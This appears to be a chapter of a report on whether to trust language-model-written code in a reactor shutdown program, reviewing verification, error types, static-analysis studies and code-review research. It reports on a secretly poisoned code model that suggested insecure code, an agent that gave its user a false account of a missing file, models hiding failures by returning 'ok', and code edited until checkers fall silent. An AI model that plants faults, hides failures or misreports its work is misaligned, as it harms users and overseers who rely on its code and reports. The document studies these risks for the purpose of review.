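Some developers compare language models with compilers and think that people will soon stop reading code. Trail of Bits reports hearing this argument repeatedly at an industry conference. When languages such as C became popular some forty years ago, some programmers disliked giving up control over the machine instructions, but the profession adopted the languages anyway. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey of language models in compiler work, also counts automatic code repair and translation between programming languages as forms of compilation.

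Trail of Bits replies that a compiler may change how a program does something but not what the program does. A compiler that breaks this rule has a bug. A language model comes with no such guarantee. For example, Trail of Bits gave three leading models a short C function that adds one to a number and asked for a Python version. All three produced the same code, with no mention that Python's whole numbers can grow without limit, while in C, adding one to the largest number has no defined result.

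The example is weaker than it looks, because the Python function gives the same result as the C function wherever the C result is defined, and in the remaining case a C compiler could also have done anything. A second example in the article is more convincing, because it shows a mistake that is ordinary for a language model but would mean a compiler was broken. Claude, Anthropic's model, rewrote a working function to fix a crash that was actually caused by two files whose names differed only in capitalisation. The program stopped crashing, but its output was now empty.

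So the comparison fails for a model on its own. It works better for a model combined with a strict check, which is the idea of Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*. In their experimental language, a programmer writes only the specification. A conventional translator turns it into statements to prove, a language model writes both the program and the proofs, and a proof checker called Dafny accepts or rejects them. The specification must also leave the model no choice about results:

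```
for every valid input x and all outputs a and b:
    if the specification allows a for x and also allows b for x, then a = b
```

A second condition requires at least one allowed output for every valid input, so contradictory specifications fail. If both conditions hold, every version of the code that passes gives the same outputs, so it no longer matters that the model writes different code each time. The table of conditions for the pressure shutdown would meet both, since its three rows cover every case without overlapping. Dafny would reject a program with `votes > 2`, but it would not detect the frozen sensors, because the table leaves them out.

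Henniger and colleagues conclude that people would almost never need to read the code. They also note that the proof covers what the program computes but not how long it takes, and that a fault in the checker would leave users dependent on an unsupervised model. Timing matters a great deal for the pressure shutdown, which has to finish within 50 milliseconds. A version that sometimes took ten seconds to reach the right answer would still be proved correct, and it could let the reactor burst. Engineers would have to check the timing separately, as they do for human-written code.

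Such checks work on code from any source, but they don't always succeed. *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* tried one set of checking tools on model-written versions of two car-software modules. In these preliminary trials (2026), model-written code could compile as well as the reference version and sometimes met the coding rules, but whether it could be fully proved depended on how complex the module was and how complete its specification.

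The generator therefore stops mattering once engineers have fixed the output and checked it, but only for the properties they checked. For other properties, the approver still needs to know what kinds of fault the author tends to leave. This matters most if someone wants a fault in the code, because that person can put it where the checks are weak.

### Faults planted on purpose

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described this problem for compilers in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A corrupted compiler can add a hidden fault to a program whose source code is clean. It can also pass the corruption on to a new version of the compiler built from clean source code. Reading the source code of the program and the compiler won't reveal the corruption, because it exists only in the compiled copies. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code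 protects people from a tool they can't trust, and he extended the point to other tools that handle programs and to hardware.

The argument applies to the ten lines whether a person or a model wrote them, because a compiler has to process them either way. Comparing the contents of the memory chips with the source code, as engineers did for Sizewell B, is a partial defence. A language model is less dangerous than Thompson's compiler in one respect, because it produces source code, where a reviewer has a chance to see a planted fault. But the model itself is harder to inspect than a compiler, because it has no readable source code that explains its behaviour.

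In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested whether programmers notice bad suggestions from a tampered model. They first surveyed 238 people, mostly computer science students. About half said they often or always trusted tools that complete a line as the programmer types, but only 12% said this about tools that write code from a description. Of those who answered a later question about poisoning (tampering with a model through its training data), 92% did not know what it was.

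Oh and colleagues then gave 30 professional developers from three companies short tasks, such as encrypting social security numbers and looking up records in a database. The developers had ten years of experience on average, and 12 of them worked in security. Ten used a completion tool, ten used a tool that generated code from a description, and ten had no AI tool but could search the internet. Both tools ran on a model that the researchers had secretly altered to suggest insecure code for these tasks.

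| Insecure result | No AI tool | Completion tool | Generation tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 4 of 9 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Weak encryption method | 1 of 9 | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Database query open to attack | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| System command open to attack | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

In the generation group, nearly all the insecure code came directly from the tool's suggestions. Almost all the programs in the study worked, so they would have passed an ordinary functional test. The security specialists did no better overall than the others. Several developers said they had checked only whether the code worked, and one blamed a lack of time.

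In the database task, nine of the ten developers without an AI tool also wrote an insecure query, so the tampering changed where the fault came from but not how often it occurred. The study had no group with an untampered model, so it cannot show how much of the difference between the groups came from the poisoning and how much from copying whatever an AI tool suggests. The groups were small, the model was far weaker than current ones, and nobody reviewed the code afterwards, as engineers would review code for a reactor. The study does show that experienced programmers in a hurry will accept planted faults from a tool, which is a good reason not to count the person using the model as an independent check on it.

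A dishonest programmer on the shutdown project could also plant a fault, writing `votes > 2` deliberately and calling it a slip if anyone noticed. Employers can check a programmer's background and limit what one person may change without a colleague's approval. The approval rule works equally well for a model, but the background check has no close equivalent. A tampered model could also put similar faults into many companies' projects at once, while a dishonest employee usually has access to only one company's.

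### What to record about the tool

If a supplier announces that one version of its model was tampered with, every plant that used the model needs to know which code came from that version. *Faster Code, Deeper Debt?*, a review of research on code written with language models, lists unclear provenance among the risks that ordinary code-checking tools fail to capture. The review (2026) calls for new tools that store and version the prompts alongside the code. For the pressure shutdown, a useful record would contain at least the following:

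| Item | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Model | Supplier, exact version, date of use, and whether the plant or the supplier ran it |
| Prompts | Every request in full, the version of the specification, and any other files the model read |
| Settings | The randomness setting, any standing instructions, and the tools the model could use |
| Output | The code exactly as the model produced it, including versions the engineers discarded |
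| Edits | Each later change, who or what made it, and why |
| Checks | Reviewers, tests and results, the compiler version, and a digital fingerprint of the installed program |

The record for code from KCG can be much shorter, because anyone with the tool can produce the same code again from the SCADE description, the generator's version and its options. A language model may not produce the same program again from the same prompts and settings, and the supplier may have withdrawn that version, so the plant has to keep the code itself. For human-written code, most projects already keep the edits and the checks, and the programmer's name and training records take the place of the model's version.

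The discarded versions matter because the more faulty programs are tested, the more likely it is that one passes by chance. If an engineer had a model write 20 programs that each fail once in 1,000 demands, and ran the 2,995-demand test on each, the chance that at least one passed would be about 64%, compared with 5% for a single program. Reporting only the successful run would make the evidence look much stronger than it was. A human team could mislead an assessor in the same way, but few teams write the same program 20 times, and a model can do it in minutes.

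## Looking for the errors each kind of author makes

Knowing who or what wrote a program also helps reviewers decide where to look for faults, because people and language models tend to make different errors. The difference is one of degree, since models learned from human-written code and nearly every fault they produce is one that people have made too.

### How the errors arise

Psychologists usually divide human errors into slips, lapses and mistakes. In a slip, a programmer means to do the right thing but does something else, such as typing `>` for `>=`. In a lapse, he forgets a step, such as updating the pressure limit in the control-room display's code after changing it in the shutdown program. In a mistake, he carries out the wrong plan correctly, for example because he read "at least two" as "more than two".

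A language model's errors come from the way it produces text, one probable fragment after another, rather than from fatigue or interruptions. If most programs in its training data handle a problem in a certain way, the model will tend to do the same, even where that is wrong for a particular reactor.

The model also has no information about the plant beyond its training data and the text it receives. An engineer may have heard from a colleague that one type of sensor takes a second to report a broken wire, far longer than the program's 50-millisecond cycle. If nobody wrote this down, the model cannot allow for it.

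Models also call functions that do not exist, because the function names seem plausible. A compiler for a language such as Ada rejects these calls, but a Python program runs normally until it reaches one, which might be in the branch that handles a failed sensor.

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) cites several attempts to classify such errors. Tambon and colleagues found misread requests, missing corner cases and invented objects in faulty functions written by models. Jesse and colleagues found that models reproduce simple one-line bugs from human code, and that the faulty line can be as statistically likely as the correct one. So a model could easily write `votes > 2` as well.

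### Two faulty versions of the shutdown program

The `votes > 2` program has a typical human fault. To illustrate the kind of fault people fear from a model, suppose an engineer asks a model to make the sensor readings more robust. The model adds the following function, and the main loop now calls `read_robust` instead of `read`.

```
last_good = invalid for every sensor      (once, at start-up)

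read_robust(sensor):
    p = read(sensor)
    if p is invalid: return last_good[sensor]
    last_good[sensor] = p
    return p
```

The main loop still contains the line `if p is invalid or p > LIMIT`, as the specification requires. But once a sensor has given one good reading, `p` can never become invalid. If the sensor then fails at normal pressure, the program will treat the pressure there as normal for as long as it runs.

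| Situation | Specification | `votes > 2` | Last good reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four sensors read normal | run | runs | runs |
| All four read high | shut down | shuts down | shuts down |
| Two are stuck low, two read high | shut down | runs | shuts down |
| Two are dead from start-up, two read normal | shut down | runs | shuts down |
| Two die during operation, two read normal | shut down | runs | runs |
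| Three die during operation, then the fourth reads high | shut down | shuts down | runs |
| All four die during operation | shut down | shuts down | runs |

Both programs pass the first two tests, which are the obvious ones to write. The last-good-reading version also passes a test with dead sensors if they are dead from the start. But if a cable fault disconnects all four sensors later, this program gives the reactor no automatic protection and reports no fault.

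Repeating the last good reading is wrong here because the specification counts an invalid reading as a vote to shut down. It can be reasonable elsewhere, and people have written a lot of code that works this way. For example, a weather display that repeats its last good reading for a few seconds is better than one that flickers.

### What the large comparisons counted

The largest comparisons of human and model-written code come from one research group. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) covered more than 500,000 samples in Python and Java. A September 2026 follow-up by Improta and colleagues extends that study and adds C, for a total of 787,562 functions, so its Python and Java results are not independent of the earlier ones.

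The researchers started from functions that people had published on GitHub. They gave each model a function's description, usually a sentence or two, and in most cases the function's name and inputs, then collected the code the model wrote. They used GPT-3.5 for Python and Java, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B for C, and DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder for all three languages.

They then ran static analysers, which examine source code without running it, on every version. They sorted the warnings into standard categories to compare languages. The table gives the share of functions with at least one warning, calculated from their counts where necessary.

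| Warning | Human | OpenAI model | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect, Python | 55% | 39% | 61% | 62% |
| Defect, Java | 34% | 35% | 70% | 27% |
| Defect, C | 46% | 42% | 49% | 46% |
| Security, Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Security, Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| Security, C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

These figures don't support a general ranking of people and models. Cotroneo and colleagues report that the models averaged 22,000 more defective Java functions than people, but DeepSeek-Coder accounts for all of the excess. The other two models averaged about 7,000 fewer than people. The models did worse than people on security in Python and Java, but not consistently in C.

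The kinds of warning differed more clearly. Human-written Java had many functions with too many branches, and human-written C had many possible buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. Model-written code more often had unused parameters, leftover debugging output and passwords written directly into the program. GPT-3.5's Python had 13,419 warnings of possible command injection, in which an attacker hides operating system commands in ordinary input, compared with 2,243 for human-written Python.

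An analyser's warning often doesn't indicate a fault, let alone a failure in operation. Nearly half of the warnings about human-written Python were for using parts of a program that other programmers had marked as internal, which breaks a convention, often on purpose. A general-purpose analyser would also miss an error such as `votes > 2`, because the same code would be correct under a different specification. The researchers did not test whether any of the functions did its job, so nobody can convert these percentages into a probability of failure on demand.

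The comparison is also between finished human code and the models' first drafts. The human functions came from published projects, where colleagues had probably reviewed and repaired some of them. The models wrote from a short description, without access to the rest of the project. The human versions may have been in their training data, though, which would make the human and model code look more alike.

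The counts are also hard to compare because the models' functions were about half as long as the human ones. Improta and colleagues think the missing lines include error handling, edge cases and input checks. In C, human code had the most high-severity security findings, with 13,565 against 5,941 for gpt-oss, but human functions averaged 26 lines against 15. Dividing by average length gives roughly 1.8 findings per thousand lines for people, 1.5 for gpt-oss, 1.9 for Qwen2.5-Coder and 5.8 for DeepSeek-Coder. Much of the apparent human disadvantage in C therefore comes from writing more code. Static analysis can't show whether the extra code was necessary.

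For the same reason, code deserves no extra trust for being short and simple. The models' code scored better than the human-written code on a standard maintainability index, but the formula gives short functions higher scores. Complexity measures were also only weakly related to the number of defects once the researchers controlled for length. An approver who used such a measure to decide which code to review would mostly pick the human-written code.

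All the models in the main comparison are well behind current ones, so the researchers also tested Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, on 600 tasks. They drew these from tasks on which at least two of the older models had done badly, so the high rates below should not be taken as typical. The table gives the share of tasks with at least one finding.

| Finding | Language | Human | Claude Opus 4.8 |
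|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | Python | 62.0% | 63.0% |
| Defect | Java | 57.5% | 64.5% |
| Defect | C | 72.0% | 68.5% |
| Security | Python | 15.5% | 28.0% |
| Security | Java | 12.5% | 16.0% |
| Security | C | 40.0% | 46.5% |

Much of the old contrast had gone. Opus wrote functions nearly as long as the human ones in Python and Java, and had about the same number of findings in total (933 against 947). The boilerplate faults of the older models may therefore be a poor guide to newer ones. The gap in security remained, but it was statistically clear only in Python. In C, Opus had 18 findings and people had 9 for possible race conditions, where the result depends on which of two operations happens first. Race conditions are a more relevant risk for the pressure shutdown than command injection, since another program might update the sensor readings during the vote.

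### Rules for safety-related C and C++

Static analysis has a more formal role in safety work, where engineers often have to follow the MISRA rules for C and C++. These rules, which began in the British car industry, ban or restrict constructs that programmers often misuse or whose behaviour the language does not define. For example, if a C program tries to read a fifth sensor from a list of four, it may use whatever comes next in memory.

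There is little direct evidence on models beyond the small car-software trials described in the previous section. The C results of Improta and colleagues are indirect evidence, because several of their checks resemble MISRA rules. For example, MISRA C discourages unused parameters. The human functions had 17,435 of them, against 22,567 for gpt-oss, 52,932 for Qwen2.5-Coder and 87,606 for DeepSeek-Coder. MISRA C also requires a program to test any error code that a function returns. DeepSeek-Coder had about 17,000 warnings for ignoring return values, far more than people or the other models. But people did worst on two other kinds of construct that MISRA restricts. Their functions had about 27,000 conversions from ordinary numbers to memory addresses, against 16,000 for gpt-oss and 18,000 for Qwen2.5-Coder, and the most bit-level operations on signed numbers. This is partly because their functions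 were longer.

An unused parameter can mean that the author forgot a requirement. Suppose a function receives four pressure readings and four flags that show whether each reading is valid, but never uses the flags. The analyser reports a minor style violation, even though the program has lost its protection against dead sensors.

Passing the rules is also weaker evidence if an agent has revised the code until the checker gave no warnings, as a person with a deadline can also do. In C, for example, writing `(void)` before a function call marks its result as deliberately ignored. Many checkers then give no warning, but the program still ignores any error the call returns.

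### Faults that pass the tests

In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) looked for code that ran and passed the available functional checks but was still insecure. They gave 150 security tasks to seven agent systems. Some tasks asked for a secure version of insecure code, and others for a repair of a known weakness in a real project. The agents produced 1,030 usable results, and after manual review the researchers confirmed 170 such cases.

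They call these silent failures, which is narrower than the meaning used so far, since it covers only security. They sorted the cases as follows:

| Type | Cases | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 82 | Left out a protection that the task needed |
| Introduction | 52 | Added a weakness that was not there before |
| Inadequacy | 36 | Added a protection that did not fully work |

In one task, a program built an operating-system command from a user's text, so the user could add other commands. The agent limited the text's length and renamed some variables, but kept the dangerous call. The code passed the tests because they used only harmless text.

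The researchers estimated how exploitable each case was, and the inadequate protections had the highest average score. `read_robust` is a similar fault because it looks like protection against bad sensors, so a reader may assume that someone has dealt with the problem.

The 170 cases do not give a general failure rate, because Bai and colleagues chose security tasks and, in later rounds, picked ones likely to show particular patterns. All seven systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that newer ones have overtaken, and no people did the same tasks. The error types are still useful for reviewers, since better models could well make the same kinds of error, only less often.

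Leith (*Between the Commits*, 2026) studied errors that an agent corrected before anyone else could see them. The agent, Claude, had written a 21,000-line Python tool that works out message formats from compiled Apple software, along with all its tests. Leith searched the session records for cases where a test failed, the agent edited something and the test then passed. Leith excluded cases where the agent had broken the code on purpose to check that a test would fail.

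The agent wrote code on 105 occasions, and on 15 of them it introduced an error that it fixed before committing the code. Eight of the errors were in the tests and four were in the program. In the other three cases, the agent had changed the program correctly but had not updated a test to match.

The 14% rate covers only the errors the tests caught. If the agent misunderstood a requirement the same way in both the program and the test, the test would pass and the error would not be counted. The rate comes from a single project, and there is no comparable figure for people, who also fix plenty of errors before committing code. For the shutdown program, the eight faulty tests are more worrying, because both faulty versions would pass a test that required the reactor to keep running with two dead sensors.

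Leith also checked what the agent told its user and found at least one factual error in between a fifth and a quarter of its responses. In one case, the user could not find a file, and the agent said it was on a separate system that the user could not reach. The file had never existed, because every attempt to create it had failed. An agent's assurance that the shutdown program handles sensor faults safely should therefore be tested rather than counted as evidence.

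### Does AI-written code fail quietly?

Parris (2026) argues in *AIRA* that AI-written code is especially prone to hiding its own failures. His explanation is that developers train models partly on human ratings, and people rate a program that crashes lower than one that returns a wrong answer. Models may therefore learn to avoid visible failure. One of his examples is a function that tries to save data and returns "ok" whether or not it succeeded.

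Parris wrote a scanner to look for such patterns and ran it on 955 files attributed to AI agents and 955 human-written ones. It produced 0.435 serious findings per AI file, 1.8 times the 0.242 per human file. The rate was higher for AI files in each of the three languages, Python, JavaScript and TypeScript.

This is some evidence for the claim, but it isn't strong. Parris designed the scanner to find what his hypothesis predicts, and he acknowledges that some of the code it flags is intentional. The AI files came from changes that agents had proposed, so some may also contain lines written by people. The human files had more than half as many findings as the AI files, so the pattern is not unique to AI. Parris also cites a study in which most test failures in agents' code were run-time errors, and calls this consistent with his view, but errors that make tests fail are easy to notice.

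The explanation is less well supported than the pattern, because Parris compared only the finished code. Someone could test the explanation by comparing the same model before and after training on human ratings.

Other evidence partly conflicts with this. In Improta and colleagues' Java results, overly broad error handlers were among the five most common warnings for human-written code, with about 10,000 cases, but not for code from any of the models. Broad handlers are a common way to hide errors. The older models often wrote no error handling, so an error would stop the program or, in C, the program might continue with a bad value. Newer agents may well write more handlers and hide more errors in them, which would fit both sets of results, but nobody has shown this.

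The approver doesn't have to settle the question. Disconnecting sensors while the program runs costs little, and it would expose `read_robust` whoever wrote it.

### Why studies of later fixes disagree

Another approach is to ignore warnings and count how often people later have to fix the code, but the published results conflict. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) describes several of them. Popescu and colleagues found that human-written lines lasted longer before someone changed them. Xia and Miller found no significant difference in how soon lines changed, but agents' code had about 1.5 times the rate of bug-fixing changes. Sawada and colleagues found that people most often changed human-written files to fix bugs, and AI-written files to add features.

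To find out why, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab followed 854,139 lines of code from 215 projects and analysed the same lines in 88 ways. Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last somewhat longer than human code. The choice of method changed the size of this difference but almost never its direction. For Devin, an agent that works largely alone, whether the code lasted longer than human code depended on the method.

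Most of the trouble came from treating lines in the same project as independent. If someone reformats a file, 500 lines may change at once for one reason, and the analysis then counts one event as 500 pieces of evidence. When the researchers treated lines as independent, 15 of 22 analyses found that people changed Devin's code sooner than human code. When they allowed for lines in one project changing together, only 3 did, which is no more than they got by shuffling the labels at random.

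Researchers also have to decide which changes were bug fixes. Many look for keywords such as "fix" in the description of a change, but this method agreed poorly with human judgement, scoring 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Language models scored about 0.7. The higher rate of bug fixes that Xia and Miller reported also depends on how the researchers classify the changes.

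Even a perfectly accurate count of later fixes would be weak evidence that a safety function works correctly. Real demands on it are so rare that the `votes > 2` program could go years without a fix.

### A checklist for the shutdown program

Each check in the table applies to both AI-written and human-written code. The first column shows whose code to check first for each fault, based on the evidence above and, where there is little evidence, on how the errors arise.

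| Check first in | Look for | Test or question for the shutdown program |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written code | Default values, old values or empty handlers that hide an error | Disconnect the sensors one by one and all together while the program runs. Does each one count as a vote? |
| AI-written code | Inputs that the code receives but never uses | Does the program actually use the validity of each reading and the reset signal? |
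| AI-written code | Assumptions that nobody stated | Do the sensors and `LIMIT` use the same units? How long can the slowest reading take? |
| AI-written code | Functions that don't exist or work differently from what the code assumes | Run every branch, including those for errors, and compare each call with the sensor's manual. |
| AI-written code | Debugging output, test values and other leftovers | Is `LIMIT` the plant's real value or one from an example? |
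| AI-written code | Tests that repeat the program's misunderstanding | Can someone work out the expected results from the specification without seeing the code? |
| Human-written code | Errors at a boundary | Try exactly one, two and three high readings, and a pressure exactly at the limit. |
| Human-written code | A change made in one place but not another | If the limit changed, does an old copy remain anywhere? |
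| Human-written code | Long functions with many branches | Can a reader trace every path from a sensor reading to the shutdown signal? |
| Human-written code | Unsafe use of memory in C | Can the loop ever read or write a fifth sensor? |
| Human-written code | Handlers that catch every kind of error | Which errors can reach the handler, and does the reactor shut down after each one? |

If an engineer has edited a model's code, or an agent has edited an engineer's, the reviewers need the whole list. They also need to ask someone who knows the sensors how those sensors can fail, since a program could pass every check in the table and still fail to detect a frozen sensor.

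## Reviewing the code, and how people misjudge it

An engineer who knows which faults to look for still has to review the change. The reviewer usually starts with the author's description, compares the new lines with the old ones and looks at the surrounding code. They then read or run the tests, ask the author about anything unclear, and approve or block the change. For the pressure shutdown, the reviewer would also have to find the part of the specification that calls for the change.

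Nobody has time to work through everything a program might do, so reviewers also rely on cues that tend to go with good code. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries and asked which cues affect their trust in a change before they examine it. For human-written changes, 78% chose the author's track record, 73% the author's familiarity with that part of the system, 60% the author's experience and 45% the size of the change. For AI-written changes, 57% chose the person who had prompted the model and 32% the reputation of the tool.

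These cues are only weak evidence that a particular line is right. A programmer with an excellent record may still have typed `votes > 2` by mistake. Neat layout and sensible names are some evidence that a person took care, because careless programmers often write messy code. They are weaker evidence in a model's code, which tends to be neat whether or not the logic is right. Passing tests mean little if the tests leave out the dangerous case.

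The `read_robust` function, which repeats a sensor's last good reading, would do well on all of these cues. It is short and well named, it passes the obvious tests, and a respected engineer might have submitted it. To find the fault, a reviewer has to follow one sensor through time. Suppose the pressure limit is 100:

| Moment | Sensor returns | `read_robust` returns | Vote in the program | Vote in the specification |
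|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 70 | 70 | no | no |
| The cable breaks | invalid | 70 | no | yes |
| The pressure rises to 120 | invalid | 70 | no | yes |

This takes about a minute, but only if the reviewer thinks of breaking the cable after the first good reading.

### Experiments that change only the label

To test whether reviewers judge only the code or are also influenced by the author's name, researchers show different people the same code under different labels.

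Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020), in *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, asked 37 computer science students to review 60 small changes that people had made to C and C++ projects. The researchers labelled each change as the work of a man, a woman or an automatic repair tool, using a photograph of a person or a picture of a computer. About half the students saw a given change under one label, and the rest saw it under another. They had 25 seconds to accept or reject each change while lying in a brain scanner that also tracked their eyes. The researchers did not tell them beforehand that the labels were false or that the study was about authorship.

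The students accepted 84.4% of the changes labelled as a woman's, 79.7% of those labelled as a man's and 78.0% of those labelled as a machine's. Huang and colleagues conclude that people are about four percentage points less likely to accept a machine's work, comparing the machine label with the average of the two human ones. They call the effect of the labels small. Most of the variation comes from the higher acceptance rate for changes labelled as a woman's. The machine and man labels differ by less than two points, which could easily be due to chance with roughly 570 decisions per label.

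The students' comments afterwards were harsher than their decisions. They described the machine-labelled changes as worse 23 times and as better 8 times. One student called the machine-labelled code more confusing and harder to read, although people had written all of it.

Bertram and colleagues (2020) also tracked reviewers' eyes. According to *An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026), the reviewers behaved differently depending on the source of a patch and preferred human-written patches, noting their readability and style.

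The largest of these experiments, reported in Singh and colleagues' *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), found no such preference. The 385 participants reviewed a set of changes and accepted or rejected a proposed revision, which was labelled as human-written for some and AI-written for others. The researchers also varied whether the code was simple or complex and whether the revision was correct. The label had no statistically supported effect on the decisions, but complexity did, with reviewers accepting wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. The researchers had expected this, reasoning that people who struggle to follow code rely more on the suggestion they are given.

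These results conflict less than they seem to. Huang and colleagues measured how often students accepted code, and a lower rate could reflect either prejudice or sensible caution. Singh and colleagues could distinguish the two because they counted mistakes. The "machine" in Huang's 2020 study was a repair tool that predated current language models, and most of the students had probably never used it, while many developers now work with AI every day. The students also saw all three labels in turn and had only seconds to decide, so first impressions could have influenced them more.

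Singh and colleagues had many participants, but with only one proposed revision per participant, they could easily have missed a difference of four points. Their result is good evidence that the label doesn't have a large effect, but it could still have a small one.

A label may also change how people check code, even if it doesn't change their verdict. Rahman and colleagues describe a laboratory study in which Tang and colleagues had 28 students check and repair code from a language model. Telling the students where the code came from increased some kinds of checking and improved some of the results.

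Labels can also mislead when every author is human. Yabesi and colleagues gave 37 students six patches for a Java program that draws charts. The researchers presented each patch as high or low priority, and its author as either a senior developer at $100 an hour or an ordinary one at $40. The author's seniority affected where the students looked but had no significant effect on their performance or on whether they accepted the code. The students rated the high-priority patches as better code, although the researchers had controlled for quality, and did not report being influenced by priority. The preprint contains passages that clearly belong to a different experiment, on the AI assistant GitHub Copilot, so these findings need confirmation.

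For someone approving safety code, complexity is a more worrying influence than the author's name, because a reviewer can decide to ignore the name but can't simply decide to find complicated code easy.

### What developers say about AI-written changes

Reviewers describe much larger differences than the label experiments found. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 64.9% of respondents initially trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones, 24.3% trusted both equally, and 10.9% trusted the AI-written ones more. The gap was about the same for experienced and inexperienced reviewers. The table compares some of their other answers.

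| Answer | Human-written change | AI-written change |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly after reasoning through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block the change if a doubt remains | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approve it and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Stop reviewing if ownership is unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

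The two rows about doubt cover the case where part of the change is probably fine but the reviewer can't verify it in the time available. We would want someone reviewing reactor shutdown code to block the change in that case, but fewer than half of the respondents would do so, even for AI-written code.

Respondents reported about as many kinds of check for AI-written changes as for human-written ones (2.9 on average, against 3.0), but the checks differed. For AI-written changes, more respondents said they would run or inspect the tests, or rewrite part of the logic themselves to compare. About half said they sometimes trust a human author's reasoning on difficult logic, while 15% said they would trust a model's output because the tests pass. Respondents put more weight on their own reasoning for AI-written changes, yet fewer said they would simulate the code in their heads (46%, against 56%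 for human-written changes).

Of the 158 people who explained why AI-written changes are harder to approve, 41% mentioned missing knowledge of the project, such as unwritten facts about how long a sensor takes to report a broken wire. Another 29% mentioned code that looks right but isn't.

Larger surveys also find limited trust. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year. In 2025, 46% of respondents distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). Libnanews' *Developers* reports that in the next survey, published on 6 October 2026, almost half of respondents trusted AI when they could easily check its work, and 6.6% would trust it with important decisions. That survey's 30,903 respondents were volunteers rather than a random sample. The newer questions asked about trust under specific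 conditions, so the answers don't show whether trust rose or fell over the year.

People can also mean different things by "trust". Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools*, interviewed 17 developers at a large technology company in 2022. One trusted an assistant even though its suggestions might not compile, because they were easy to modify. That developer found the tool useful but still intended to check its code. Interviewees also said their trust depended on the stakes and the task's complexity, which a single survey percentage doesn't show.

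### How often a person reviews an agent's change

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, which users give to projects they like. They found that 61% of the pull requests had no recorded review and another 23% had reviews only from AI agents. People visibly took part in reviewing the other 16%.

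These numbers mostly reflect which projects use agents. In the projects where Duma and colleagues had changes by both agents and people, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' changes and 30.8% of the human-written ones. An agent's change was slightly more likely than a person's to get some review. So within these projects, there is no sign that people systematically skipped AI-written changes, though they often left no trace of reviewing either kind.

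About a quarter of human reviewers' comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix an error, compared with under 2% of their comments on human-written changes. Counting such instructions as review would overstate how much people had examined the code. But the records also miss anyone who read a change carefully and approved it without commenting. Duma and colleagues did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

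*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one company for more than two years. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. By April 2026 they had nearly done so, and the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written. The number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, and the number of reviewers to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review.

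| Share of changes with | Early in the study | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had time to review only a limited number of changes carefully, and to have approved the rest without comment or left them to a machine. A reviewer may still have read a change carefully before approving it without comment, but the record doesn't show whether they did.

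At this company too, AI-written changes fared no worse than others. After He and colleagues allowed for author, month and size, AI-written changes were about as likely as the rest to get a human review, but they took about 20% longer to get from their first human review into the official code. Everyone's code got less review, including that of engineers who still wrote by hand.

The share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed stable, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They acknowledge that the figure misses defects and incidents. It would miss `votes > 2`, for example, because nobody would have a reason to reverse that code until two sensors stuck low during an overpressure.

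### Why people don't always do what they say

In January 2026, Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, published a survey in which 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly. TechRadar's *Devs don't trust AI code* reports that only 48% always checked it before committing it, though some of the others may check nearly every time. The Japanese site @IT, in *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026), adds that Sonar surveyed more than 1,100 developers who had used AI at work, and that 58% used it for mission-critical services. Such services may be critical only to a business, so this figure does not show how many developers used AI for safety functions.

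The practitioners' answers and the project records may differ partly because different people produced them. The reviewers who would block a doubtful change may not work on the projects that Duma and colleagues studied. A better test would compare the same people's answers with their own review histories.

But there are good reasons to expect a real gap. In their survey, Rahman and colleagues put human-written and AI-written changes side by side and asked about the difference, which encourages people to name one. At work, a reviewer sees one change at a time, often without knowing how much of it a model wrote. Blocking it means writing an explanation and holding up a colleague, while approving it takes one click. Reviewers may also never open some changes, and so have no chance to block them.

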